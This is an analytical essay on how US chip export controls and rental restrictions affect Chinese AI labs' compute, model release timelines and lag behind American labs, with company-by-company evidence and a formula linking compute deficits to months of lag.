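Low prices account for part of the difference. A standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 with the most expensive version of Claude, according to 虎嗅网, which cites Rhodium Group. Chinese developers also give up income by publishing their models, which lets other companies sell access to them. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to an estimate in 张. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash in August, 12 other companies were selling access to it on OpenRouter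 within a day, and 26 within three weeks. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens there fell from 88% to 22%.

The chip shortage also reduces revenue, because labs turn paying customers away. That makes it hard to say how much Chinese companies could afford if the controls ended, since their income would probably rise with their chip supply.

Even the largest companies are now short of spare cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 but minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. The free cash flow of five big American companies fell similarly, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they raised a net $163 billion of debt in those six months to fund their plans. Chinese AI companies have relied on share sales and bank loans and made little use of bonds.

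Part of Tencent's outflow comes from paying early. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without the $13 billion it paid in advance for compute. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Tencent expects these advance payments to decline as it secures long-term contracts. Payments that large in one quarter mean that Tencent is short of reliable supply but not yet short of money.

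### How many more chips would they have bought?

One rough estimate starts from the cash that the companies didn't spend. The 170 billion yuan that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had left in 2025 is about $25 billion. Suppose that each H100e costs $30,000, including its share of the servers, network and building. Then the three companies could have bought

$25 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 830,000 H100e

without borrowing anything. That is close to the 879,000 chips that Washington had licensed for China by May 2026, though buyers may ask for licences for more chips than they end up ordering.

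Adding 830,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million would raise it by about 30%. China's share of world supply would rise from 14% to about 18%. World supply would stay at 20 million because other buyers would have had to go without those chips.

The estimate could be too low. It covers one year and three companies, and leaves out ByteDance, which plans to spend more than any of them. It also assumes that the three would not have borrowed, although Moody's describes their cash reserves as large. At $20,000 per H100e, a plausible price for newer chips, the estimate would rise to 1.25 million.

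But a company that could freely buy Nvidia's best chips would have less reason to buy Huawei's, rent chips abroad or pay smugglers. If the three companies had used their extra chips to replace 400,000 H100e from those sources, China's total would have risen by only 430,000 H100e, or about 15%.

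## What happened when the supply of chips was cut or reopened?

The average gap between Chinese and American models reflects money, talent and a head start as well as chips. A sudden change in chip supply is better evidence of the effect of chips, because you can compare a lab with itself before and after. Moonshot has much the same researchers and investors as before the November 2026 rule, so differences in talent or money couldn't explain why its next model took twice as long as usual.

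Comparing Chinese labs' models from before and after a cut or reopening shows the effect of chip supply only if the supply really changed, the change had time to affect a finished model, and nothing else important happened in the same months. None of the four main cuts and reopenings since 2023 meets all three conditions.

### How long a cut takes to show

In an invented but plausible timeline, a lab orders chips in January. Delivery and installation take three months, the training run takes another three, and reinforcement learning and testing take two, so the model comes out in September. If a new rule cancels the order in January, the lab's releases will look normal for eight months, or longer if it can use older chips.

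Losing rented chips hurts a company sooner than being blocked from buying new ones, which would have taken time to install. Rented chips are already running, so a half-finished training run may have to stop at once. A company also can't stockpile rented chips as it can the ones it buys.

### October 2023: a cut with a long fuse

The October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, but Chinese companies kept the ones they already had. One would expect the rule to have little effect for about a year, then to put Chinese labs at a growing disadvantage as American clusters outgrew the Chinese stock of chips.

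The lag followed almost the opposite course. By Epoch AI's measure, it was already about eight months when the rule took effect and peaked at 14 months in May 2024, too early for the rule to explain much of the rise. Chinese labs narrowed the gap when the shortage should have begun to show. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1.

Even so, the cut may have kept the lag from shrinking further. Chinese companies could still buy H20s and rent chips abroad, so they lost less compute than the rule implied. Reasoning models had also just appeared, and followers could copy the method with relatively little compute.

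### April to July 2025: the H20 stop

Nvidia told investors in May 2025 that it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to late July. At an assumed $12,000 per chip, that is about 670,000 H20s. Together they have the computing power of only 100,000 H100s, but as much memory bandwidth as 800,000. The halt in sales should therefore have hurt serving and reinforcement learning more than pre-training, starting in late 2025.

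Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, while sales were still blocked, but it had trained the model on H800s, so the release doesn't show how the block affected training. By the end of the year, Chinese models were about eight months behind on Epoch's index. That is one month more than the average, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

Smuggling also rose while H20 sales were stopped, replacing some of the lost chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips came around the same time but wasn't a direct result of losing H20s. When the US allowed sales again, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying, so there was no clear recovery in supply to compare with the cut.

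### January 2026: a reopening that works as a placebo

If the H200 rule had brought in large numbers of chips, better Chinese models should have followed towards the end of 2026. Chinese models did gain on American ones, but too early for H200 imports to explain it. DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind in the spring, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July.

The January rule does not seem to explain the change in the lag, despite the timing. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after both models had come out, and neither company made either model. The lag can evidently move by two or three months without any H200s, partly because different testers measure it differently. A change of that size after the November 2026 rule would therefore be very weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

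The few H200s that did arrive could still matter in 2027. 10,000 of them could pre-train a model of K3's size in 6 to 13 weeks if they match the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run and work 80% of the time.

### November 2026: a cut to rented chips

The November rule is the most promising test so far because it targets the chips that some labs seem to use for their best models. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. On the same assumptions as before, pre-training K3 on the roughly 760 H100s that the rule allows without a licence would take between 18 months and a little over three years.

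Most of what is known about the effects comes from four companies in the ten days after the rule's release. The forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai are from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the answers those two companies gave on their earnings calls.

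| Company | Expected effect | Who said it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 12 months or more between major releases instead of six, if it loses all its overseas compute | Unnamed people |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, planned for November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Unnamed people |
| Tencent | The next Hunyuan model will take longer, but serving users is unaffected | Martin Lau, president, and James Mitchell, chief strategy officer |
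| Alibaba | Cloud growth of 30% to 45% next year, down from 53%; too early to say for Qwen | Eddie Wu, chief executive |

#### Moonshot

The six-month interval fits Moonshot's record if K2.5 counts as a major release. K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the next would be due in January 2027. A 12-month interval would move it to July 2027, which matches Cornelißen's forecast of mid-2027 for Kimi K4.

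But K2.5 was K2 with more training. Moonshot's next model with a new design, K3, came out a year after K2. If K4 also has a new design and comes out in July 2027, it will have taken no longer than K3 did, so its release date alone won't be evidence of a slowdown.

K4 may also take longer because it is bigger. Moonshot was already planning a significantly larger model than K3 in July, and looking for more Blackwell chips to train it, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. If compute is the bottleneck, then

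months between releases = compute needed for the release ÷ compute available per month

Suppose a model needs six units of compute and the lab has one unit a month. The model takes six months. It would take 12 if the lab lost half its compute, or if the lab kept all its compute but decided to build a model that needs twice as much. A lab can hide a loss of compute by building a smaller model and releasing it on time.

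Moonshot's actions are better evidence than the forecast. In the week of the announcement, it scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price per chip that Tencent pays in Japan, the deal would have covered about 1,900 B200s, enough to pre-train another K3 in three to six months. The cancellation is a real loss for this one lab unless it finds the chips elsewhere.

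Europe no longer looks like an easy alternative, because the rule applies there too. *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026) describes a CNBC report that Moonshot tried to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. Renting 8,000 would exceed the rule's threshold of roughly 330 B200s by a factor of about 24. That many chips could pre-train a model of K3's size in three to six weeks, though Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted them for serving and only asked about training clusters. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) notes that American law still allowed such rentals when the search became public in early November. Moonshot was therefore responding to the existing shortage, not to the rule.

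Moonshot may have another source of chips inside China. According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that the company had rented 32 servers there with Nvidia's B300, a chip Nvidia can't sell to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be only 256 chips. But if the report is right, outsiders can't assume that a lab barred from renting abroad has lost all its best chips.

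#### Z.ai

The delay to GLM-5.5 is weak evidence about the chip rule's effect because the model was already running late. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, and a rule that took effect on 19 November can't have caused much of a delay by the end of that month. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same source expected the chip rule to delay the release further, from the end of the year into 2027.

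The size of GLM-5.5 could also help explain its delay. It has roughly three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Because Z.ai has kept releasing other models while GLM-5.5 is late, a count of its releases would not show the delay.

#### Tencent

Tencent's statement is more reliable because named executives made it to investors. Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of Hunyuan would take longer to train. Mitchell said the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly serves models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Both statements would make sense if Tencent has enough chips to serve models but depends on foreign ones to train them.

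Neither executive said how long the delay would be, but Tencent's recent releases give a rough baseline. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in late April and the full version in July, then a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full version on 4 November. The two previews were four months apart. At that pace, a preview of Hy5 would come out around the end of December 2026 and the full version in about March 2027. This baseline is weak because it rests on one interval, from a period when Tencent was rebuilding its model team and catching up fast.

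Tencent was short of compute before the rule. In August the head of its cloud business, Dowson Tong, wrote in an internal magazine that a serious company-wide shortage had slowed model training (郑 (2026), in *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*). Tong was responding to criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had a reason to blame chips. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the Hunyuan team also wants its next model to be much bigger than Hy4. A bigger model would take longer to train even with the same chips.

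Mitchell said that Tencent was withdrawing from some contracts for compute it had already paid for, because of the recent changes, and that it might get some of the money back in later quarters. Tencent is still due to get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, according to a Financial Times report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). That deal is far above the rule's threshold, so whether Tencent keeps those chips will be an early sign of how strictly Washington applies the rule.

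#### Alibaba

Alibaba has forecast slower cloud growth but not a delayed model release. At the forecast rates, next year's cloud revenue will be 5% to 15% lower than if growth had stayed at 53%. Wu expects growth to return to 50% or more by 2028. The Japanese brokerage Mizuho also expects a delay rather than lasting damage, and says scarce compute could support Alibaba's prices and margins, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Higher prices could offset some of the lost sales, so revenue is a poor measure of how much compute Alibaba loses.

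Wu told investors that chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head can already support the training of even extremely large models. Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips, because it plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong. Large-scale production will begin only in 2027 and 2028. 饶 reports that the next T-Head chip, the V900, is due to go on sale in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its new AI compute after 2027, according to Caixin. If the rule slows Qwen, the effect should therefore be largest in 2027, before T-Head's chips arrive in large numbers.

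### How much weight to give the early reports

The statements from Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent all suggest that models will be released later, but they are mostly forecasts, and the worst one applies only if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute. The rule allows licences, though, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February to get them. Moonshot has a share sale ahead, so it has little reason to invent bad news about itself, but outsiders can't check what unnamed people say about its schedule.

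Rental prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own statements. Index figures in The Business Times show that renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19, or 7% less, on one day in November. The newspaper also reports that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. This suggests that Chinese demand for chips abroad has fallen, although new chips reaching the market could also explain the price drop. If American labs rent the chips that Chinese labs give up, they will gain compute while Chinese labs lose it, which will widen the gap between them.

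At nearly the same time, American companies were getting better at blocking distillation, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. The H200 halt also reduced the supply of chips, so it doesn't weaken the case that compute matters, but it makes the effect of the remote-access rule harder to isolate. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that Washington is considering further limits on chipmaking equipment and AI memory. The article also quotes experts who expect the November rule to squeeze supply in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up development of its own chips.

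### What would show a real effect by the end of 2027

If overseas data centres stop serving Chinese labs in February 2027, the weaker or delayed models should start to appear around mid-2027. The thresholds in this table are judgements, set far enough from the past record that ordinary variation is unlikely to reach them.

| What to watch | Record so far | Sign of a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest open Chinese training run | K3 used three to seven times as much as K2, a year earlier | No run much larger than K3's |
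| Moonshot's next model with a new design | K2 in July 2025, K3 in July 2026 | K4 arrives after October 2027, or is no larger than K3 |
| Tencent's next Hunyuan model | Four months between the Hy3 and Hy4 previews | No Hy5 preview before July 2027 |
| Chinese lag on Epoch AI's index | Seven months on average since 2023 | An average above ten months from July to December 2027 |

Training compute is the most direct of these measures, and outsiders can often estimate it for open-weight models. The lag grows by a month for every month in which neither country releases a better model, so it should be averaged over several months. It could look several months longer the day before K4 came out than the day after.

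None of these signs would show whether lost compute or blocked distillation was responsible. Comparing companies could help, because the two changes should affect different ones. ByteDance and Tencent have large contracts for chips abroad but don't appear in Anthropic's accusations of distillation. DeepSeek does, but it has thousands of Nvidia chips of its own. If ByteDance and Tencent fall behind while DeepSeek keeps pace with American labs, lost compute is the more likely cause. If DeepSeek slows down and the other two don't, distillation probably mattered more. Moonshot and Alibaba don't help distinguish the causes because both changes affect them.

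The comparison also depends on how many licences the Bureau of Industry and Security grants. If it approves most of the large contracts, Chinese labs will have lost little compute, and steady progress in 2027 would not show whether they could have managed with less.

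## How much has the chip shortage slowed Chinese progress?

The changes in chip supply so far don't give a clean answer, but you can work out how long a lag a shortage of a given size should cause. If the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency improves a-fold, its effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year. A follower with the same methods but 1/k of the compute is where the leader was when its effective compute was k times smaller. The lag L, in years, is the time the leader took to grow by that factor:

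(g × a)^L = k

L = ln k ÷ ln(g × a)

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. A tenfold deficit then causes a lag of

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years

or about ten months. The calculation also works backwards: a lag of seven and a half months implies a deficit of 15^(7.5/12) ≈ 5.4.

### Putting in current estimates

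Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Future growth may be slower. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a guess of about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Labs can increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while, by running training for longer or giving it a larger share of their chips, but they can't do so forever.

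Efficiency is much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates models' capabilities to the logarithm of their training compute and attributes to better methods any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so errors in the compute estimates affect the result. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold.

| Yearly growth in training compute (g) | Yearly growth in efficiency (a) | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Deficit implied by a seven-month lag |
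|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2-fold | 12.0 months | 3.8-fold |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 10.2 months | 4.9-fold |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 7.1 months | 9.8-fold |
| 5-fold | 50-fold | 5.0 months | 25-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 10-fold | 7.8 months | 8.0-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 8.6 months | 6.5-fold |

With Epoch AI's current values, a tenfold compute deficit gives a lag of seven months, which is the average Epoch AI has measured since 2023. MIRI's range of 16- to 60-fold a year would shorten that lag to between five and six months.

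Faster progress shortens the lag in months because the follower needs less time to make up the same factor. If progress at the frontier slowed, the lag could grow even if Chinese labs kept all their chips.

### Does the lag need a special explanation?

Most estimates of the compute gap between American and Chinese labs are around tenfold or higher. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1 used ten times as much. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). The national totals give a smaller ratio, about seven to one, but they include chips that aren't used for frontier models.

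If methods improve tenfold a year, a tenfold compute deficit explains the seven-month lag without any special Chinese efficiency. If they improve only threefold, the lag should have been ten months, and Chinese labs must have made up a factor of two in some other way. Distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models, could easily account for that. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap "several times". If distillation gives a threefold benefit, a seven-month lag would be consistent with a deficit of about 29-fold instead of 9.8-fold.

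Delays in copying have the opposite effect. Even a lab that learned about a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If methods reach the follower d years late, the lag becomes

L = (ln k + d × ln a) ÷ ln(g × a)

If the delay is three months and methods improve tenfold a year, a seven-month lag implies a compute deficit of only 5.5-fold. The measured lag is therefore consistent with anything from a modest shortage to a very large one.

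The formula also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes whose benefits grow with scale made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured in logarithms. One was the move to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. In the extreme case, all efficiency gains come from scale, and a follower can match the leader's earlier model only once its own training compute has grown to the same size:

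L = ln k ÷ ln g

A tenfold compute deficit would then mean a lag of 17 months. China's seven-month lag would correspond to a deficit of only 2.6-fold, and the difference would need a lot of explaining. This extreme case is probably wrong, because Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave investors a more pessimistic estimate in July 2026. According to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute. For a 20-fold deficit, the formula gives a lag of 13 months if efficiency improves threefold a year and nine months if it improves tenfold.

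DeepSeek also wanted to cut its lag to between three and six months. Without more compute, it would need methods about three to ten times as efficient as its American rivals'. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. DeepSeek did suspend its next fundraising round days after the comments went viral, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

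### How much compute would China have had?

The formula gives the lag that a compute deficit causes, whatever the reason for the deficit. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs lacked compute because of the export controls, weaker domestic chips and much less access to capital. Some of the deficit would therefore have remained without the controls.

To estimate the controls' share, you need to know only how many times more compute China would have had. If its total had been m times as large, the lag would have been shorter by

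ln m ÷ ln(g × a) years

The scenarios below start from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, leave American compute unchanged, and assume that training runs grow in proportion to that total. The lower figure in each range assumes efficiency improves tenfold a year, and the higher figure assumes threefold.

| Scenario | Assumption | China's compute, compared with its actual total | Change in the lag |
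|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale, limited by cash | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spend their spare cash from 2025 on chips | 1.15 to 1.3 times | 0.4 to 1.2 months shorter |
| Free sale on a large scale | China buys three million H200s | 2.1 times | 2.2 to 3.2 months shorter |
| No limits on chipmaking machines | China makes four times as many AI chips of its own | 2.0 times | 2.1 to 3.0 months shorter |
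| No workarounds | Chinese firms have no smuggled or rented chips | 0.48 times | 2.2 to 3.2 months longer |

The figure of three million H200s comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' argument against selling the chips to China. At $25,000 each, they would cost $75 billion, more than half of what Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest in AI in 2026. The fourfold increase in Chinese chip production is a guess, since nobody knows how well SMIC would have done with the best lithography machines.

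Combining the second and third scenarios would triple China's compute and shorten the lag by 3.4 to 4.9 months. On these assumptions, the controls explain from less than one month to nearly five months of the seven-month lag. A figure near the low end is more plausible for the chip rules alone, because Chinese companies would have had trouble paying for much more compute. But their past spending may understate what they would have raised if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

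The scenarios also leave out the chips that American labs would have lost to Chinese buyers, which would have narrowed the gap further.

### When less compute also means fewer discoveries

So far, the follower has received the leader's methods for free. A lab that had to discover them itself would also suffer because it could run fewer experiments. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for output that depends on two inputs. Here the inputs are researchers and the compute for their experiments:

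speed of progress in methods = constant × researchers^0.5 × compute^0.5

With an exponent of 0.5 on compute, cutting compute to a fifth while keeping the same researchers slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5 ≈ 2.2. One forum commenter derived an exponent of 0.43 from survey answers collected for the forecast *AI 2027*, which gives a factor of 2.0. The commenter estimated that a fivefold cut would make progress in methods about half as fast.

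At half speed, a threefold yearly gain becomes 1.7-fold, and a tenfold gain becomes 3.2-fold. If the isolated lab still increased its training compute fivefold a year, it would fall another 2.4 to 3.5 months behind each year, adding seven to 11 months to its original lag after three years.

The Chinese lag has not grown like that since 2023. The most likely reason is that Chinese labs learn many of their methods from others, though their compute deficit may also have been less than fivefold at first.

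The exponents are the weakest part of this calculation, because they are little more than informed guesses. The function also assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing compute, which is doubtful for methods that researchers can test only in large training runs. If every researcher needed a fixed amount of compute, a fivefold cut in compute would slow progress by a factor of five, not two.

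Extra researchers may also help less than the function implies, because they have to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this limit as a parameter missing from models of automated research, and warns that the debate relies on less reliable data than most people realize.

Compute would matter more if AI systems did all the research. A lab with a fifth of the compute could then run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers. The commenter assumed that the number of researchers has a weaker effect than experiment compute, with an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.5. That gives a slowdown of 5^(0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 3.3, which he rounded up to 3.5.

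### Do the controls work?

People who think the controls have failed can cite Huawei's chips as well as the short lag. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model of Kimi K3's size in about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s might take five days. Training on Chinese chips would be slow and expensive, but possible. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than six times that many 950DTs in 2026. Tech Buzz China concludes that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese labs design models rather than whether they can build them.

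The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have also sped up China's drive to make its own chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. But Beijing had started its main chip programmes years before the 2022 rule, and Huawei's total output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

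Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has warned about Huawei's growing strength in AI computing. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao defends the warning, arguing that China can connect many weaker chips into one powerful system. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since it earned billions of dollars a year in China before Washington tightened export controls.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the commercial case for loosening the controls, arguing that they may not work and that they keep American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 153.5 in November 2025 to 166 in September 2026, which contradicts the paper's February claim that AI progress had plateaued.

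Supporters of the controls reply that the restrictions started late. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success largely to mistakes in the 2022 rule. Officials expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a replacement for the banned chips. They didn't know that Nvidia could make finished A100s comply by blowing tiny electrical fuses in them to slow their links to other chips. The government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but didn't change it until October 2023.

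On this view, the effect should grow as American companies install chips that China can't buy. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, said in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models. Z.ai listed its shares that month, so Tang had a reason to play down the gap, though stressing it could help the company argue for more chips or state support.

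Even a large delayed effect of the chip shortage could be hard to see. Each doubling of the Chinese labs' compute deficit adds only about two to three months to their lag, so the deficit could double without moving the lag outside its past range of four to 14 months.

Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs and wants tighter rules, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, evasion and distillation. It forecasts an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the lag formula, that much extra compute would produce a lead of seven to 11 months, so the forecast requires other advantages too.

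Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute grows into an advantage in methods. The Cobb-Douglas function partly supports this. If Chinese labs had an 11-fold compute deficit and had to discover every new method themselves, they would be about 17 months behind after two years. But they could still read published research, so a lead that long would require American companies to keep their methods unusually secret.

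A third view is that the controls mainly limit how widely China can use AI. AI Frontiers argued in July 2025 that Chinese models were competitive but that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, probably for lack of chips. It also found almost no Chinese AI infrastructure abroad. The one example was a plan for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. AI Frontiers also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, so poor management could explain some of these limits.

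This view fits the rationing of 2026 better than the others, but serving users also leaves fewer chips for research. Lin said meeting daily demand already took up most of Chinese labs' compute, while OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts into next-generation research.

Liang has blamed chips since at least 2024, when he said money had never been DeepSeek's problem. The 2026 minutes are less clear-cut, attributing every difference between the two countries' AI to computing resources but also mentioning lower Chinese investment. According to Liang, the largest models had around 800 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek could not have afforded to train one that big even with all its new funding. He was trying to raise money at the time, but if he was right, lifting the controls would not have been enough for DeepSeek to match the biggest American training runs.

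### What if everyone had less compute?

China's record can't show how much AI progress would slow if the leading labs lost chips too, for example under an international agreement to limit compute.

If every lab in the world had a fifth of its present compute, and training compute still grew fivefold a year from there, the lag formula gives an initial setback of five to seven months. Progress in methods would also slow everywhere, because no lab would have a better-equipped one to learn from. If methods improved at half their present speed, the frontier would be 14 to 16 months behind its original path after three years. If only one lab were short of compute and it could copy the leader's methods, it would still be only five to seven months behind the leader by then.

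The uncertainty is greater if training compute stops growing. Progress would then depend entirely on better methods. If these kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow at about 41% of its present speed on a log scale. At tenfold a year, it would grow at 59%. But if recent gains came mostly from methods that work better at larger scale, progress could nearly stop.

The Chinese case can't settle which of these is right, because Chinese labs' own training runs have kept growing.
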